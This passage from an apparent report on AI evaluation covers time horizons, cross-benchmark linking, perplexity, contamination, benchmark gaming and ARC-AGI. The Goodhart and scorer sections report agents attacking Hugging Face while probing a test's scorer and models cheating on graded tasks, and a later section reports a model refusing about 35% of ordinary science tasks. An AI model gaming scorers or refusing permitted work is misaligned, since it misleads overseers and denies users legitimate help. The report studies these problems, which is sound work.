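The set of tasks does have a ceiling, however. To locate the 50% point, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as ones it completes. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, which left little evidence of where it would start to fail. The shortage of difficult tasks that saturates an ordinary benchmark therefore produced a wide margin of error here, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. In May 2026, METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were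 unreliable with its current tasks.

METR can add longer tasks, but they are expensive to make, because timing a one-month task directly requires a skilled person to spend a month on it. Long tasks are also hard to grade automatically. Lee points out that METR's tasks, like those in most benchmarks, are well-defined and self-contained, whereas people at work often have to decide what needs doing, deal with others and change their goals along the way.

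Task length isn't the same as difficulty. Copying a telephone directory takes longer than finding a subtle mistake in a proof, but it requires less skill. The time horizon measures the length of well-specified tasks a model can finish, so it is informative about human work of that kind, but less so about abilities that don't depend on length.

### Linking scores across tests

Educational testers use item response theory to compare students who sat different exams. The same method can compare AI models if some of them have taken more than one test. Suppose an easy test has a difficulty of 0, and every test has a discrimination of 1. Model X scores 73% on the easy test, so the method's formula gives X an ability of 1. X scores 27% on a harder test, so that test must have a difficulty of 2. Model Y scores 73% on the harder test, so its ability is 3. The method places X and Y two units apart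 even though Y never took the easy test. The formula predicts that Y would score 95% on it.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes how to do this for many models and benchmarks at once. Epoch AI developed the method with researchers from Google DeepMind and uses it as the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the index estimates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty together, and uses Bayesian statistics to show how uncertain the estimates are. The scale has no maximum, and Epoch AI sets it so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

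The index can show steady progress where scores on a single benchmark would flatten out. Epoch AI found that the best score had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis launched its own version, the Progress Index, which it describes as an estimate from item response theory that can be used to compare models released years apart.

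Linking still needs tests that the best models can't fully solve. The formula gives 100% only for infinite ability, so a perfect score sets a lower limit on a model's capability but no upper limit. A Bayesian method keeps the estimate finite by adding an assumption about which abilities are plausible. If every benchmark were saturated, that assumption would largely determine the estimate. A linked index can therefore still tell the best models apart after FrontierMath Tier 4 is saturated, as long as other benchmarks in the index are not.

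The numbers are also hard to interpret. Readers can't tell from a score of 150 what a model can do, and Globaia notes that earlier scores can shift by a few points when Epoch recalculates the index with new data. The steady rise in scores also depends on the assumed shape of the curve. If someone stretched the upper part of the ability scale and changed the curve to match, the new curve would fit the benchmark scores exactly as well, but the same progress would appear to accelerate.

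A single scale also assumes that the same things are hard for all models. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* objects that some benchmarks are trivial for people but hard for AI, so no single order of difficulty fits both. It tries four abilities instead of one. The objection is stronger for comparing models with people than for comparing models with each other, because models' scores on different benchmarks were strongly correlated in Zhu's data.

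*Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions* presents another approach, ADeLe, which rates the difficulty of questions on 18 dimensions and reports the levels a model can handle. Adding new models doesn't change the existing scores, and each level corresponds to a description of what a model can do. The scales don't saturate, because they measure difficulty rather than the percentage of correct answers, but researchers still need questions at the higher levels to test whether a model has reached them.

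### OpenAI's perplexity proposal

*Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued in late 2026 that AI companies should compare their base models by how well they predict text, a measure that doesn't use questions. It also argued that the companies should agree on limits to development based partly on this measure. A base model is the result of pretraining, in which a model learns from a very large collection of data, before developers train it further to reason or follow instructions.

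A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to each possible next token. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next, then over N tokens

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)/N

Perplexity is e raised to this number, and lower values of both mean better predictions. On its own internal code, OpenAI reported a figure of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began to produce results in mathematics that Pachocki calls groundbreaking. If these figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell from 2.7 to 2.1, where 2.7 means that GPT-3.5 was on average as uncertain about the next token as someone choosing among 2.7 equally likely options.

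Scoring systems on how well they predict text removes some common causes of saturation. The text itself contains the right answers, so nobody has to write a key, and every token counts toward the score, so small improvements can be visible. Pachocki also argues that benchmarks go out of date as abilities change, while progress in prediction has continued to bring new abilities from GPT-2 onwards. The idea has a long history. Legg and Hutter included text compression, which is mathematically equivalent to prediction, among the tests of intelligence they described.

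Perplexity also has a lower limit, because text often has several reasonable continuations and even an ideal model couldn't always predict the right one. The lowest achievable log-perplexity is the entropy of the text, and OpenAI acknowledges that it doesn't know this value for its data. The fall from 0.99 to 0.76 removed 39% of the avoidable error if the limit is 0.4, or 59% if it is 0.6. As models approach the limit, further gains will look small even if they matter a great deal.

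Comparing different companies' models is difficult too, because companies use different test data and divide text into tokens differently. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that Microsoft avoided this problem by testing its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's data, with OpenAI's permission, and dividing the text into the same tokens. The model scored 0.819, close to the score of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggested measuring the error per byte of text instead, which would allow for different tokens, but companies would still need to agree on which text to use.

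Predicting text well is also different from giving correct answers. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Google DeepMind researchers object that a low perplexity score doesn't prove accuracy. Pachocki supports a connection by pointing to new abilities that appeared as perplexity fell, but he admits nobody could have said in advance which abilities would appear at which value. Many other things improved over the same years, so the pattern doesn't show how much of the gain came from better prediction.

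Perplexity's biggest weakness, which OpenAI acknowledges, is that it leaves out improvements made after pretraining. Mowshowitz observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar values on OpenAI's graph, although they came out almost three years apart. A change in how OpenAI divides text into tokens may hide some improvement. Over the same period, METR's estimate of the time horizon rose from about 4 minutes to about 6 hours, mostly because of methods such as training models to reason step by step. A milestone based on perplexity alone would have missed most of that progress.

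## Contamination and gaming: when scores rise without the ability

A contaminated or gamed test gives false information, whereas a saturated one gives little information about the best systems. Contamination is often accidental and gaming is usually deliberate, but a developer can also game a test through a series of defensible choices that all happen to favour its own model. Companies have a motive to game tests because topping the benchmark tables helps them win customers and hire engineers (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, Fortune).

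### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Embedded Agency* (2019) and *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) both use David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's classification of four ways this happens.

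Regressional Goodhart occurs because every score reflects both ability and luck, so selecting the top scorer also selects for luck. Suppose the true scores of a group of models average 60% with a standard deviation of 4 points, and the test adds random error with a standard deviation of 2 points. Ability then accounts for 16/(16 + 4), or four fifths, of the variance in scores, so a model that scores 70% has an expected true score of 68%. *Embedded Agency* treats this as the easiest variant to correct, because Bayes' rule gives the size of the correction.

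Question selection can also lower a model's score. Humanity's Last Exam kept only questions that five chosen models had failed. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) points out that this puts those five at an unfair disadvantage to any newer model, even one that is no better.

In extremal Goodhart, scores track ability over the normal range but not at the extremes. Suppose a sixth of the tasks in a coding benchmark have faulty grading. Among average models, those that program better still score higher. But once a model has solved all the correctly graded tasks, it can gain points only by guessing or remembering what the faulty graders accept.

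Causal Goodhart occurs when a feature correlates with quality but doesn't cause it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Informative answers tend to be longer and better, but padding an answer doesn't make it more informative. If people who vote on chatbots' answers treat length as a sign of quality, a developer can win votes by training its model to write more.

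In adversarial Goodhart, someone manipulates the measure on purpose. The programmers of the chatbot Eugene Goostman did this by giving the chatbot the character of a thirteen-year-old. A model can also manipulate the measure itself. In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* described its own models as too weak to do this but said later ones might. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face during a test of hacking skills. METR investigated and reported in August that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test's scorer worked.

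How much damage the error does depends on how large it can get. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses a simple model,

M = G + ξ

where M is the measure, G is the goal and ξ is the error. If the errors follow a normal distribution, very large ones are extremely rare, and systems with a higher M still tend to have a higher G. If large errors are common enough compared with large differences in G, the relationship reverses among the top scorers, and a higher M goes with a lower G. Chance variation between test runs is of the first kind. A loophole in the grading software can cause an error of the second kind, because a weak system that finds it may score 100% and outrank every honest one.

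### Training on the test

Early studies of language models found a lot of contamination. Wohnig and colleagues cite audits in which over 45% of the material in some question-answering benchmarks overlapped with other text. When researchers hid answers in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on many academic subjects, GPT-4 supplied them in 57% of cases, well above chance. Another common check is to search for runs of words that appear in both the test and the training data. This requires access to the training data, which companies rarely give, and can miss paraphrases.

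The most detailed recent evidence concerns SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 open-source projects. In each task, the model receives a real bug report and the code from before the fix. It edits the code, and hidden tests check that the bug is gone and that everything else still works. OpenAI released the set in August 2024 after engineers had screened 1,699 tasks from an earlier version. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company later stopped using it.

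The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or the benchmark. It chose 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and had at least six engineers examine each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required details that weren't in the description, such as a particular function name. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features missing from the description, and 5.1% had other faults.

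These percentages come to about 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. If all of them were impossible and the rest were sound, a perfect programmer with no inside knowledge would score about 84%, so a score of 80.9% was already close to the limit.

Some models had information about the tasks beyond what they were given. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description did not specify, and GPT-5.2 stated in its written reasoning roughly which version of the software had introduced it. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about every task: GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. For some tasks, each model reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description. Gemini did so for one task when given only the task's ID.

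The audit proves exposure but doesn't measure its effect on scores. If GPT-5.2 solved all 31 tasks from memory, contamination added about six points to its score. But it may have guessed some of the hidden requirements from each project's naming conventions, which would make the effect smaller. OpenAI published examples of recalled tasks but not the proportion each model recalled, so its claim that gains increasingly reflect exposure to the benchmark is plausible but unquantified. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

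OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, in its place. The best score on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too, and withdrew its recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken, and panels of five engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken.

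The best model scored 80.3%, although no model could score much above 70% without cheating if every broken task were impossible. This is partly because some faults make a task easier. When the tests check too little, an incomplete fix passes, and the engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark. They judged about another 25% broken in other ways, and if all of those tasks were impossible, the limit would still be about 75%. So the best model must have passed some tasks that the engineers thought unfair. It may have guessed or memorized the answers, or the engineers may have been too strict. OpenAI's earlier check had found some contamination in SWE-bench Pro, though much less than in SWE-bench Verified, and no model had reproduced a complete fix word for word.

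Any test that draws on public records is open to contamination. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which uses known software vulnerabilities, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* acknowledges concerns that exposure to historical vulnerabilities may have affected benchmark results.

### Publishing the best of many results

A developer can also raise a score without touching the training data, by testing a model several times and publishing the best result. Suppose a model's true score is 60% and each measurement has a standard error of 2 points, about right for a test with 600 questions. The developer tries ten configurations, such as different prompts, none of which makes the model any better. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the probability that the best of the ten results is no higher than x is

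P(best ≤ x) = Φ((x − 60)/2)^10

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. For x = 63 this is 0.933^10, or 50%, so the published score is as likely as not to exceed 63%. The table gives the average best result for different numbers of configurations.

| Configurations tried | Expected best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% |
| 2 | 61.1% |
| 5 | 62.3% |
| 10 | 63.1% |
| 27 | 64.0% |
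| 100 | 65.0% |

In practice, configurations usually share some of their error because they all face the same questions, which may happen to suit the model. If half of the variance is shared, the expected best score of ten falls to 62.2%. If some configurations are better than others, part of the gain is real. The developer can check whether it is by running the winning configuration on new questions, where a configuration that won only by luck would average 60%.

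The best-documented case of such selection is Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors type a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about two million of these contests, involving 243 models, from January 2024 to April 2025. It found that the organisers let a few companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4.

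The version on the leaderboard also wasn't necessarily the one the public could use. Critics accused Meta of publishing Llama 4 results from an internal version. Meta denied reports that it had artificially boosted the scores, but Yann LeCun, its former chief AI scientist, later said the company had "fudged" them, according to Forlini.

Singh and colleagues found that access to data was unequal too. They estimate that Google received 19.2% of all Arena data and OpenAI 20.4%, while the developers of 83 open-weight models, whose parameters are published, received 29.7% between them. In an experiment, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70% increased its win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a test with the same kind of questions. Companies with more of the data therefore have an advantage on the leaderboard that other developers can't match. The gain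 doesn't prove gaming, because training on real people's requests could make a model more useful to them.

Several of the researchers disclose that they work for Cohere, an AI company that competes on the same leaderboard. The researchers recommend that the organisers publish every score, including those of private versions, and limit how many versions a company can test at once, for example to three.

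### Choosing the harness and the effort setting

A better harness or more computing time can also raise a score while the model stays the same. On Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, Claude Opus 5.5 scores 35 at its lowest effort setting and 58 at its highest, which costs ten times as much per task. This isn't gaming if customers can buy the same setting and the publisher names it alongside the score. But a comparison is misleading when the two models have different set-ups. In *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, The Next Web admits that it made this mistake when it compared Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from a more basic harness.

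Published scores can also change quickly. Forlini compared archived copies of OpenAI's announcement of Astra, which launched on 3 September 2026, and found that several figures changed within hours.

| Figure | First version | Later that day | On 4 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, hallucination rate | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, hallucination rate | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% |
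| GPT-5.6 Sol, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's version of ExploitBench | 5.5% | 11.5% | 11.5%, under review |

The hallucination rate measures how often a model makes things up. OpenAI said most evaluations vary by a few points depending on the exact model version, the harness and the run, and that it had made fixes so the numbers were its best estimates. The 11.5% for Sol came from an effort setting that customers couldn't buy.

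Stanford AI researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy suspected "benchmaxxing", the practice of rerunning evaluations under different conditions to get the highest score. They also complained that Astra's system card, the technical document published with the model, gave "barely any details" about the hallucination test and omitted the number of items. That number matters because chance could easily explain a drop from 4.2% to 2% on 100 items, but on 1,000 items the drop would be nearly three standard errors.

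The revisions are weak evidence of deliberate manipulation. OpenAI reversed several of them, and others favoured its competitors, including higher scores for two Claude models on a medical benchmark. One problem in FrontierMath Tier 4 is worth more than two points, so Claude Fable 5.1's ten-point drop is about four problems. The complaint about disclosure is stronger, because readers had no way to tell why the scores had changed. OpenAI did say in its announcement that its scores are the maximum at any effort setting, so it was open about picking the best of several results. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at the company Snorkel AI, wasn't surprised by last-minute changes but wants companies to report what they changed in the test whenever they revise a score.

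### Exploiting the scorer

A model exploits the scorer when it satisfies the grading program without doing the task. Weak tests, like some in SWE-bench Pro, can accept an incomplete fix even if the model made an honest attempt. A capable model may also look for the answers or interfere with the grading, and the evaluator then has to decide how to score those attempts.

In June 2026 METR published three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol, which differ in how they count cheating, and warned that the figures weren't robust. To see how much the counting method can matter, suppose a model attempts 100 tasks that each take a skilled person two hours. It completes 50 honestly, cheats on 20 and fails 30. The horizons in the table use METR's type of curve with a β of 0.6.

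| How the evaluator counts cheating | Success rate | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 50% | 2 hours |
| Left out of the results | 62.5% | 3.6 hours |
| As success | 70% | 5.3 hours |

Counting cheating as failure is the best rule for measuring how long a task the model can reliably do as asked. But it may underestimate ability, since a model that cheated might have been able to finish the task honestly. Leaving those attempts out assumes the model would have done as well on them as on the others, which is doubtful if it cheats mostly when stuck. Counting them as successes measures only what the scorer rewards. Under all three rules, undetected cheating counts as success.

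### Private tests

Keeping the questions secret is the most common defence against contamination. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis launched version 5 of its Intelligence Index, the first in which tests with private questions or withheld answers make up most of the score (60%). Open-weight models fell further behind. The best of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 12 points behind the leader, compared with 3 points on the previous version, and its weights had not yet been released. Models whose weights were already public were at least 26 points behind.

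One explanation is that contamination raised the earlier scores of open-weight models. If so, these models should be closer to the leaders on public tests than on private ones. The table compares the top score with the best open-weight score on five of the nine tests, and takes its list of private tests from Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*.

| Test | Private | Top score | Best open-weight score | Gap |
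|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Diamond | No | 68% | 37% | 31 points |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | No | 63% | 34% | 29 points |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | No | 67% | 67% | 0 points |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | Yes | 72% | 45% | 27 points |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Yes | 46% | 28% | 18 points |

The average gap is almost the same on the public tests (20 points) as on the private ones (22.5), and the two widest gaps are on public tests. Contamination could have helped Kimi get the top score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, but that test was also in the previous version, so contamination there can't explain why the gap grew. Artificial Analysis had replaced or upgraded five of the nine tests, and harder questions can separate models that scored about the same on easier ones.

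The change of tasks therefore explains the drop better than contamination does, though five tests are too few to be sure. A fairer check would give the same models public and private questions of the same type and difficulty. In version 5, AA-Omniscience comes closest to this. It is a knowledge test from which Artificial Analysis removed questions that were public or too easy. Scores fell by an average of 2 points, with a median of 0.6. This suggests that public questions had not inflated most models' scores by much, but the average could hide a larger effect on a few.

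Using private questions also exposes them, because an evaluator normally has to send them to a company's servers to test its commercial model. ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the ARC-AGI tests, requires companies to agree to retain none of the data. It still calls the questions it sends them "semi-private" because some may leak over time.

*Claude's Benchmark Problems* reported that in June 2026 ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests on Claude Fable 5 because the model's terms required Anthropic to retain data. ARC Prize said it would publish results if it could test the model without handing over the questions. Its decision protected the questions for testing later models, but at the time nobody could use them to compare Fable 5 with other models.

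ARC Prize also checks for leaks by comparing scores on its public and semi-private questions. Anyone can train on the public ones, so if the gap between the two scores narrows, the semi-private questions may have become exposed too. This check works less well when both scores approach 100%, because the gap narrows anyway.

### New questions and sealed examinations

Questions written after a model's training has ended can't have been in its training data. LiveBench, for example, adds new questions every month. Wohnig and colleagues say this approach slows leaks but depends on one team's continued work. New questions also make scores from different months hard to compare unless someone adjusts for difficulty.

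A developer can train a model on a *type* of question even when the test's own questions are new or private. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes results from a separate set of puzzle games called Witness. On a game with common mechanics, Claude Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before its first move. On a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than the older Opus 4.8. Training on similar games would produce this pattern, though the results couldn't show what data Anthropic had used. Greg Kamradt, president of ARC Prize, replied that one bad result could be an isolated lapse and that Opus 5 had improved on Witness overall. Testers would need results on many more unfamiliar games to tell practice from general ability.

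Wohnig and colleagues propose replacing self-reported scores with something like the exams that people sit for university or the bar. Their design, PeerBench, works roughly like this:

1. Contributors write questions and publish a digital fingerprint of the questions and answers. The fingerprint reveals nothing about them but would expose any later change.
2. Every model takes the test in the same sealed computing environment, which records and signs all the inputs and outputs.
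3. After each round, the organisers retire a fixed share of the questions and replace them.
4. They publish some of the retired questions so that others can check them. Contributors whose questions turn out to be poor lose influence over the scores, and anyone caught leaking questions faces disqualification.

A sealed environment would solve the problem that ARC Prize had with Fable 5, but only if companies agreed to run their models on someone else's computers. Companies whose most valuable asset is their secret parameters have good reason to refuse. If the questions go to the company's servers instead, the examination is no longer sealed. Much of the quality control also happens after the test, when the scores are already public. Three experts had screened each task in SWE-bench Verified, and OpenAI still needed panels of engineers to find its faults, so volunteers may miss a lot. Wohnig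 and colleagues have built only a prototype, which they present as an addition to open benchmarks.

### Independent runs

An independent evaluator can test every model with the same harness and has less reason than the developer to publish only the best result. When OpenAI released Astra with large gains on its own list of benchmarks, Artificial Analysis gave it 61 on the version of the Intelligence Index then in use, the same score as GPT-5.6 Sol. The two sets of tests are largely different, and a model can improve on one without improving on the other, so these findings don't contradict OpenAI's results, although Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* says they do. They do show how much a company's choice of benchmarks can affect the impression it gives of a model.

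Independent evaluators can also have trouble testing the model they mean to test. On Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long tasks, Claude Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks. It classified science questions as cybersecurity or biology and handed them to the older Claude Opus 4.8 midway, recording the switch in a separate log. The evaluators compared Fable 5 with other models twice, once on the tasks it did alone and once on all the tasks, including those where Opus helped. The first comparison is a better measure of Fable 5's ability, although it covers only tasks that didn't trigger the safeguards. The second is closer to what a customer would get.

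### The cost of secrecy

Anyone can read the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, so OpenAI could show that the benchmark was faulty. Only the owner of a private test and the people it trusts can find such faults. Wohnig and colleagues object that private tests leave one organisation in control of the questions, the scoring and who may take part, so outsiders can't tell whether a higher score reflects better ability or a favourable choice of questions. The owner may also have a commercial interest. FrontierCode 2.0, which makes up 15% of the Intelligence Index, belongs to Cognition, which sells AI coding tools.

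An AI company that pays for a private test might ask to see the questions. If it then trained a model on them or on close imitations, nobody outside the company could detect it from the score. ARC Prize accepts donations from AI companies, but it publishes its donors' names and gives them no access to its private questions. Staff and board members with a personal interest in a company take no part in decisions about testing it. Three academics review the policy but don't check individual results, so the public still has to trust that ARC Prize follows its own rules.

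Publishing retired questions would let outsiders find errors without inflating the next model's score. But by then people may already have used the scores to choose a product, settle a bet or announce a milestone.

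## Generality as learning new tasks: universal intelligence and ARC-AGI

Test makers keep questions secret so that a system has to work out the answers instead of remembering them. Some researchers build the same requirement into their definition of general capability, calling a system general if it can learn tasks it has never seen before. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a mathematical measure of this kind in 2007. François Chollet proposed a rival in 2019, along with the first of the ARC-AGI benchmarks, in which a machine has to solve unfamiliar puzzles from very little information.

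### Universal intelligence

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Hutter started from an informal definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turned it into a formula.

At each step, an agent chooses an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. In one example, the environment tosses two coins and the agent guesses how many will land heads. With fair coins the agent should always guess one, but if the coins are biased, an intelligent agent will notice and change its guess. Nobody explains the goal, so the agent has to infer it from the rewards, much as an animal does in training.

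The universal intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in environment μ.
- E contains every environment whose behaviour a computer program can describe and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it, while a long random string usually has no description much shorter than itself.
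- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight that the environment gets. Each extra bit of complexity halves the weight, so an environment that is ten bits more complex counts about a thousandth as much.

Infinitely many environments can't all have the same weight, so Legg and Hutter applied Occam's razor and gave simpler ones more weight. Asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8, most people say 10. The polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits the four numbers, but its next value is 58. On an IQ test, 10 is the correct answer because it follows from the simpler rule, and Legg and Hutter's formula likewise favours agents that expect simple rules.

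Deep Blue would get a very low score, because chess is a single, fairly complex environment with little weight and it would fail in nearly all the others. A simple program that recorded which action had earned the most reward after each observation would score higher. One that also remembered its previous move would do better still, because it could discover that alternating between two actions earns reward. AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every possible environment and always picks the action with the highest expected reward, would get the maximum score. Legg and Hutter did not know how humans would score, but they suspected that people might not do especially well, because much of the brain is specialised for the human senses.

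Nobody can calculate these scores. Proving that a program is the shortest description of an environment requires ruling out every shorter program, but some programs run forever, and Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine which ones will stop. Legg and Hutter accepted this because they were offering a definition rather than a test. They compared it with the definition of a random sequence. No finite set of checks can prove that a sequence is random, but statisticians can still check for many kinds of pattern.

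The weights also depend on the programming language. Switching languages changes an environment's complexity by a limited number of bits, which hardly matters for a very long description, but each additional bit halves the environment's weight. In a language with a built-in command for chess, chess would have a short description and therefore a large weight, so Deep Blue would score fairly high. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports measuring performance across many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a basis for the weights.

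### The anytime test

In *Measuring universal intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010) set out to turn Legg and Hutter's definition into a test for a person, an ape or a machine that the examiner could stop at any time. They estimated that the sixteen or so simplest environments hold about 95% of the weight in Legg and Hutter's formula. An agent could therefore get most of the available score with a good strategy for each of those environments and a way to tell them apart.

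They made three changes to the environments. First, they replaced Kolmogorov complexity with a measure that adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. Under this measure, a program that never stops has infinite complexity, so the search for the best program can end. Second, they left out environments where the agent's actions stop affecting the rewards. Third, they let rewards range from −1 to 1 and required that an agent acting at random average zero, so that an agent's score doesn't rise or fall just because an environment gives generally high or low rewards.

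The test then adapts to whoever is taking it:

1. It starts with the simplest environments and a tiny time limit, such as a microsecond.
2. The agent interacts with an environment it hasn't seen before until the time runs out, and the examiner records its average reward.
3. A positive reward raises the complexity of the next environment and a negative one lowers it. An average reward of 0.5, for example, raises it by 25%.
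4. The time limit grows by half, and the process repeats.
5. When the test stops, the score is the average reward over all the environments.

A person can't do anything in a microsecond, so they score zero at first, but the time limit passes one second after about 35 rounds. An agent can't raise its score by failing on purpose to get easier problems, because the negative rewards count towards the score.

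One of the sample environments is a row of cups, each black or white. The agent presses a button to change the colour of one cup, and the environment also changes a cup every turn. The agent gains a point when all the cups are white and loses one when they are all black. The task gets harder as the row gets longer.

The result is a better approximation of the idea behind universal intelligence than of its numerical value. A strong agent soon moves on to complex environments, to which Legg and Hutter's measure gives almost no weight. A short test also favours fast agents, unless the examiner uses a second version that limits the number of moves instead of the time. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe left open how long the test would need to assess a human or an ape. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), Legg and Veness also tried to approximate the measure and agreed that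 building a practical test from it was not straightforward.

### Skill that developers can buy

Neither measure asks how an agent came by its abilities. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, thinks that this is the most important question. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. Developers can raise a system's skill at a task by giving it more training data or by building in knowledge of the task.
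2. With enough of either, a system that learns badly can still become highly skilled.
3. So skill at one task says little about how the system would cope with a different one.
4. Intelligence is therefore the efficiency with which a system turns its experience and prior knowledge into new skills.

Chollet separates the process that learns from the product of learning. A method for training neural networks on games is an "intelligent system" in his terms, and the finished network that plays one game is a "skill program". High skill belongs to the second and doesn't prove much about the first. His measure, slightly simplified in notation, is

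I = average over tasks of [ ω × θ × Σ p(C) × GD/(P + E) ]

The average covers a stated set of tasks. For each task, θ is the level of skill that counts as solving it and ω is how much we value doing so. The sum runs over the courses of training, C, that bring the system to that level, and p(C) is the probability of each. The remaining three terms are measured against the shortest program that solves the task:

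- P, the priors, is the fraction of that solution already contained in the system before training.
- E, experience, is the amount of relevant information that the system takes from training, as a fraction of the solution's length. A slow learner that needs the same lesson repeatedly has it counted each time, so E can exceed 1.
- GD, the generalization difficulty, is the fraction of the solution that a person could not get from the untrained system together with the simplest program that handles the training examples perfectly. It is high when the test requires behaviour quite different from what was enough in training.

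The table works this out for three invented systems that reach the same skill at the same task.

| System | P | E | GD | GD/(P + E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick learner | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| Slow learner | 0.1 | 2.9 | 0.6 | 0.20 |
| System built for the task | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

An ordinary benchmark would give all three systems the same score. The quick learner and the purpose-built system have the same total of priors and experience, but the purpose-built system needs to generalize very little because it already contains most of the solution. A system with the whole solution built in would not need to generalize at all, so it would score zero.

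This formula can't be computed either, because it also depends on the lengths of shortest programs, but Chollet offered it as a guide to designing tests. He argued that a fair comparison between a machine and a person needs a shared set of tasks, a fixed level of skill that both can reach, and similar prior knowledge. Matching prior knowledge is the hard part, because nobody can measure everything a person or a neural network already knows. He therefore used puzzles that need only what psychologists call core knowledge, a small set of ideas people have from very early in life. These include the ideas that objects persist and collide and that some things act with a purpose, along with simple geometry, such as symmetry and the difference between inside and outside, and basic physics, such as gravity.

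*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, accepts that acquiring skills efficiently is a sign of intelligence but doubts that the everyday notion reduces to it. A patient choosing between two doctors has no reason to care which one needed fewer years at medical school. Chollet's measure is more useful for predicting how a system will handle tasks nobody prepared it for, and handling such tasks is what "general" means in this first sense.

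### ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

Chollet published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, with his 2019 paper. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid by colouring the right cells. In a simple case, the first grids contain green outlines, some closed and some with gaps, and the second grids show the same outlines with the closed ones filled in yellow.

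Every ARC-AGI task has its own rule, which was meant to make memorizing answers useless. Each task also gives only a handful of examples, too few for statistical methods that rely on large amounts of data. The first contest, in 2020, drew 913 teams. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the winner solved about 20% of the private tasks by trying huge numbers of combinations of handwritten operations, and similar methods dominated for the next three years.

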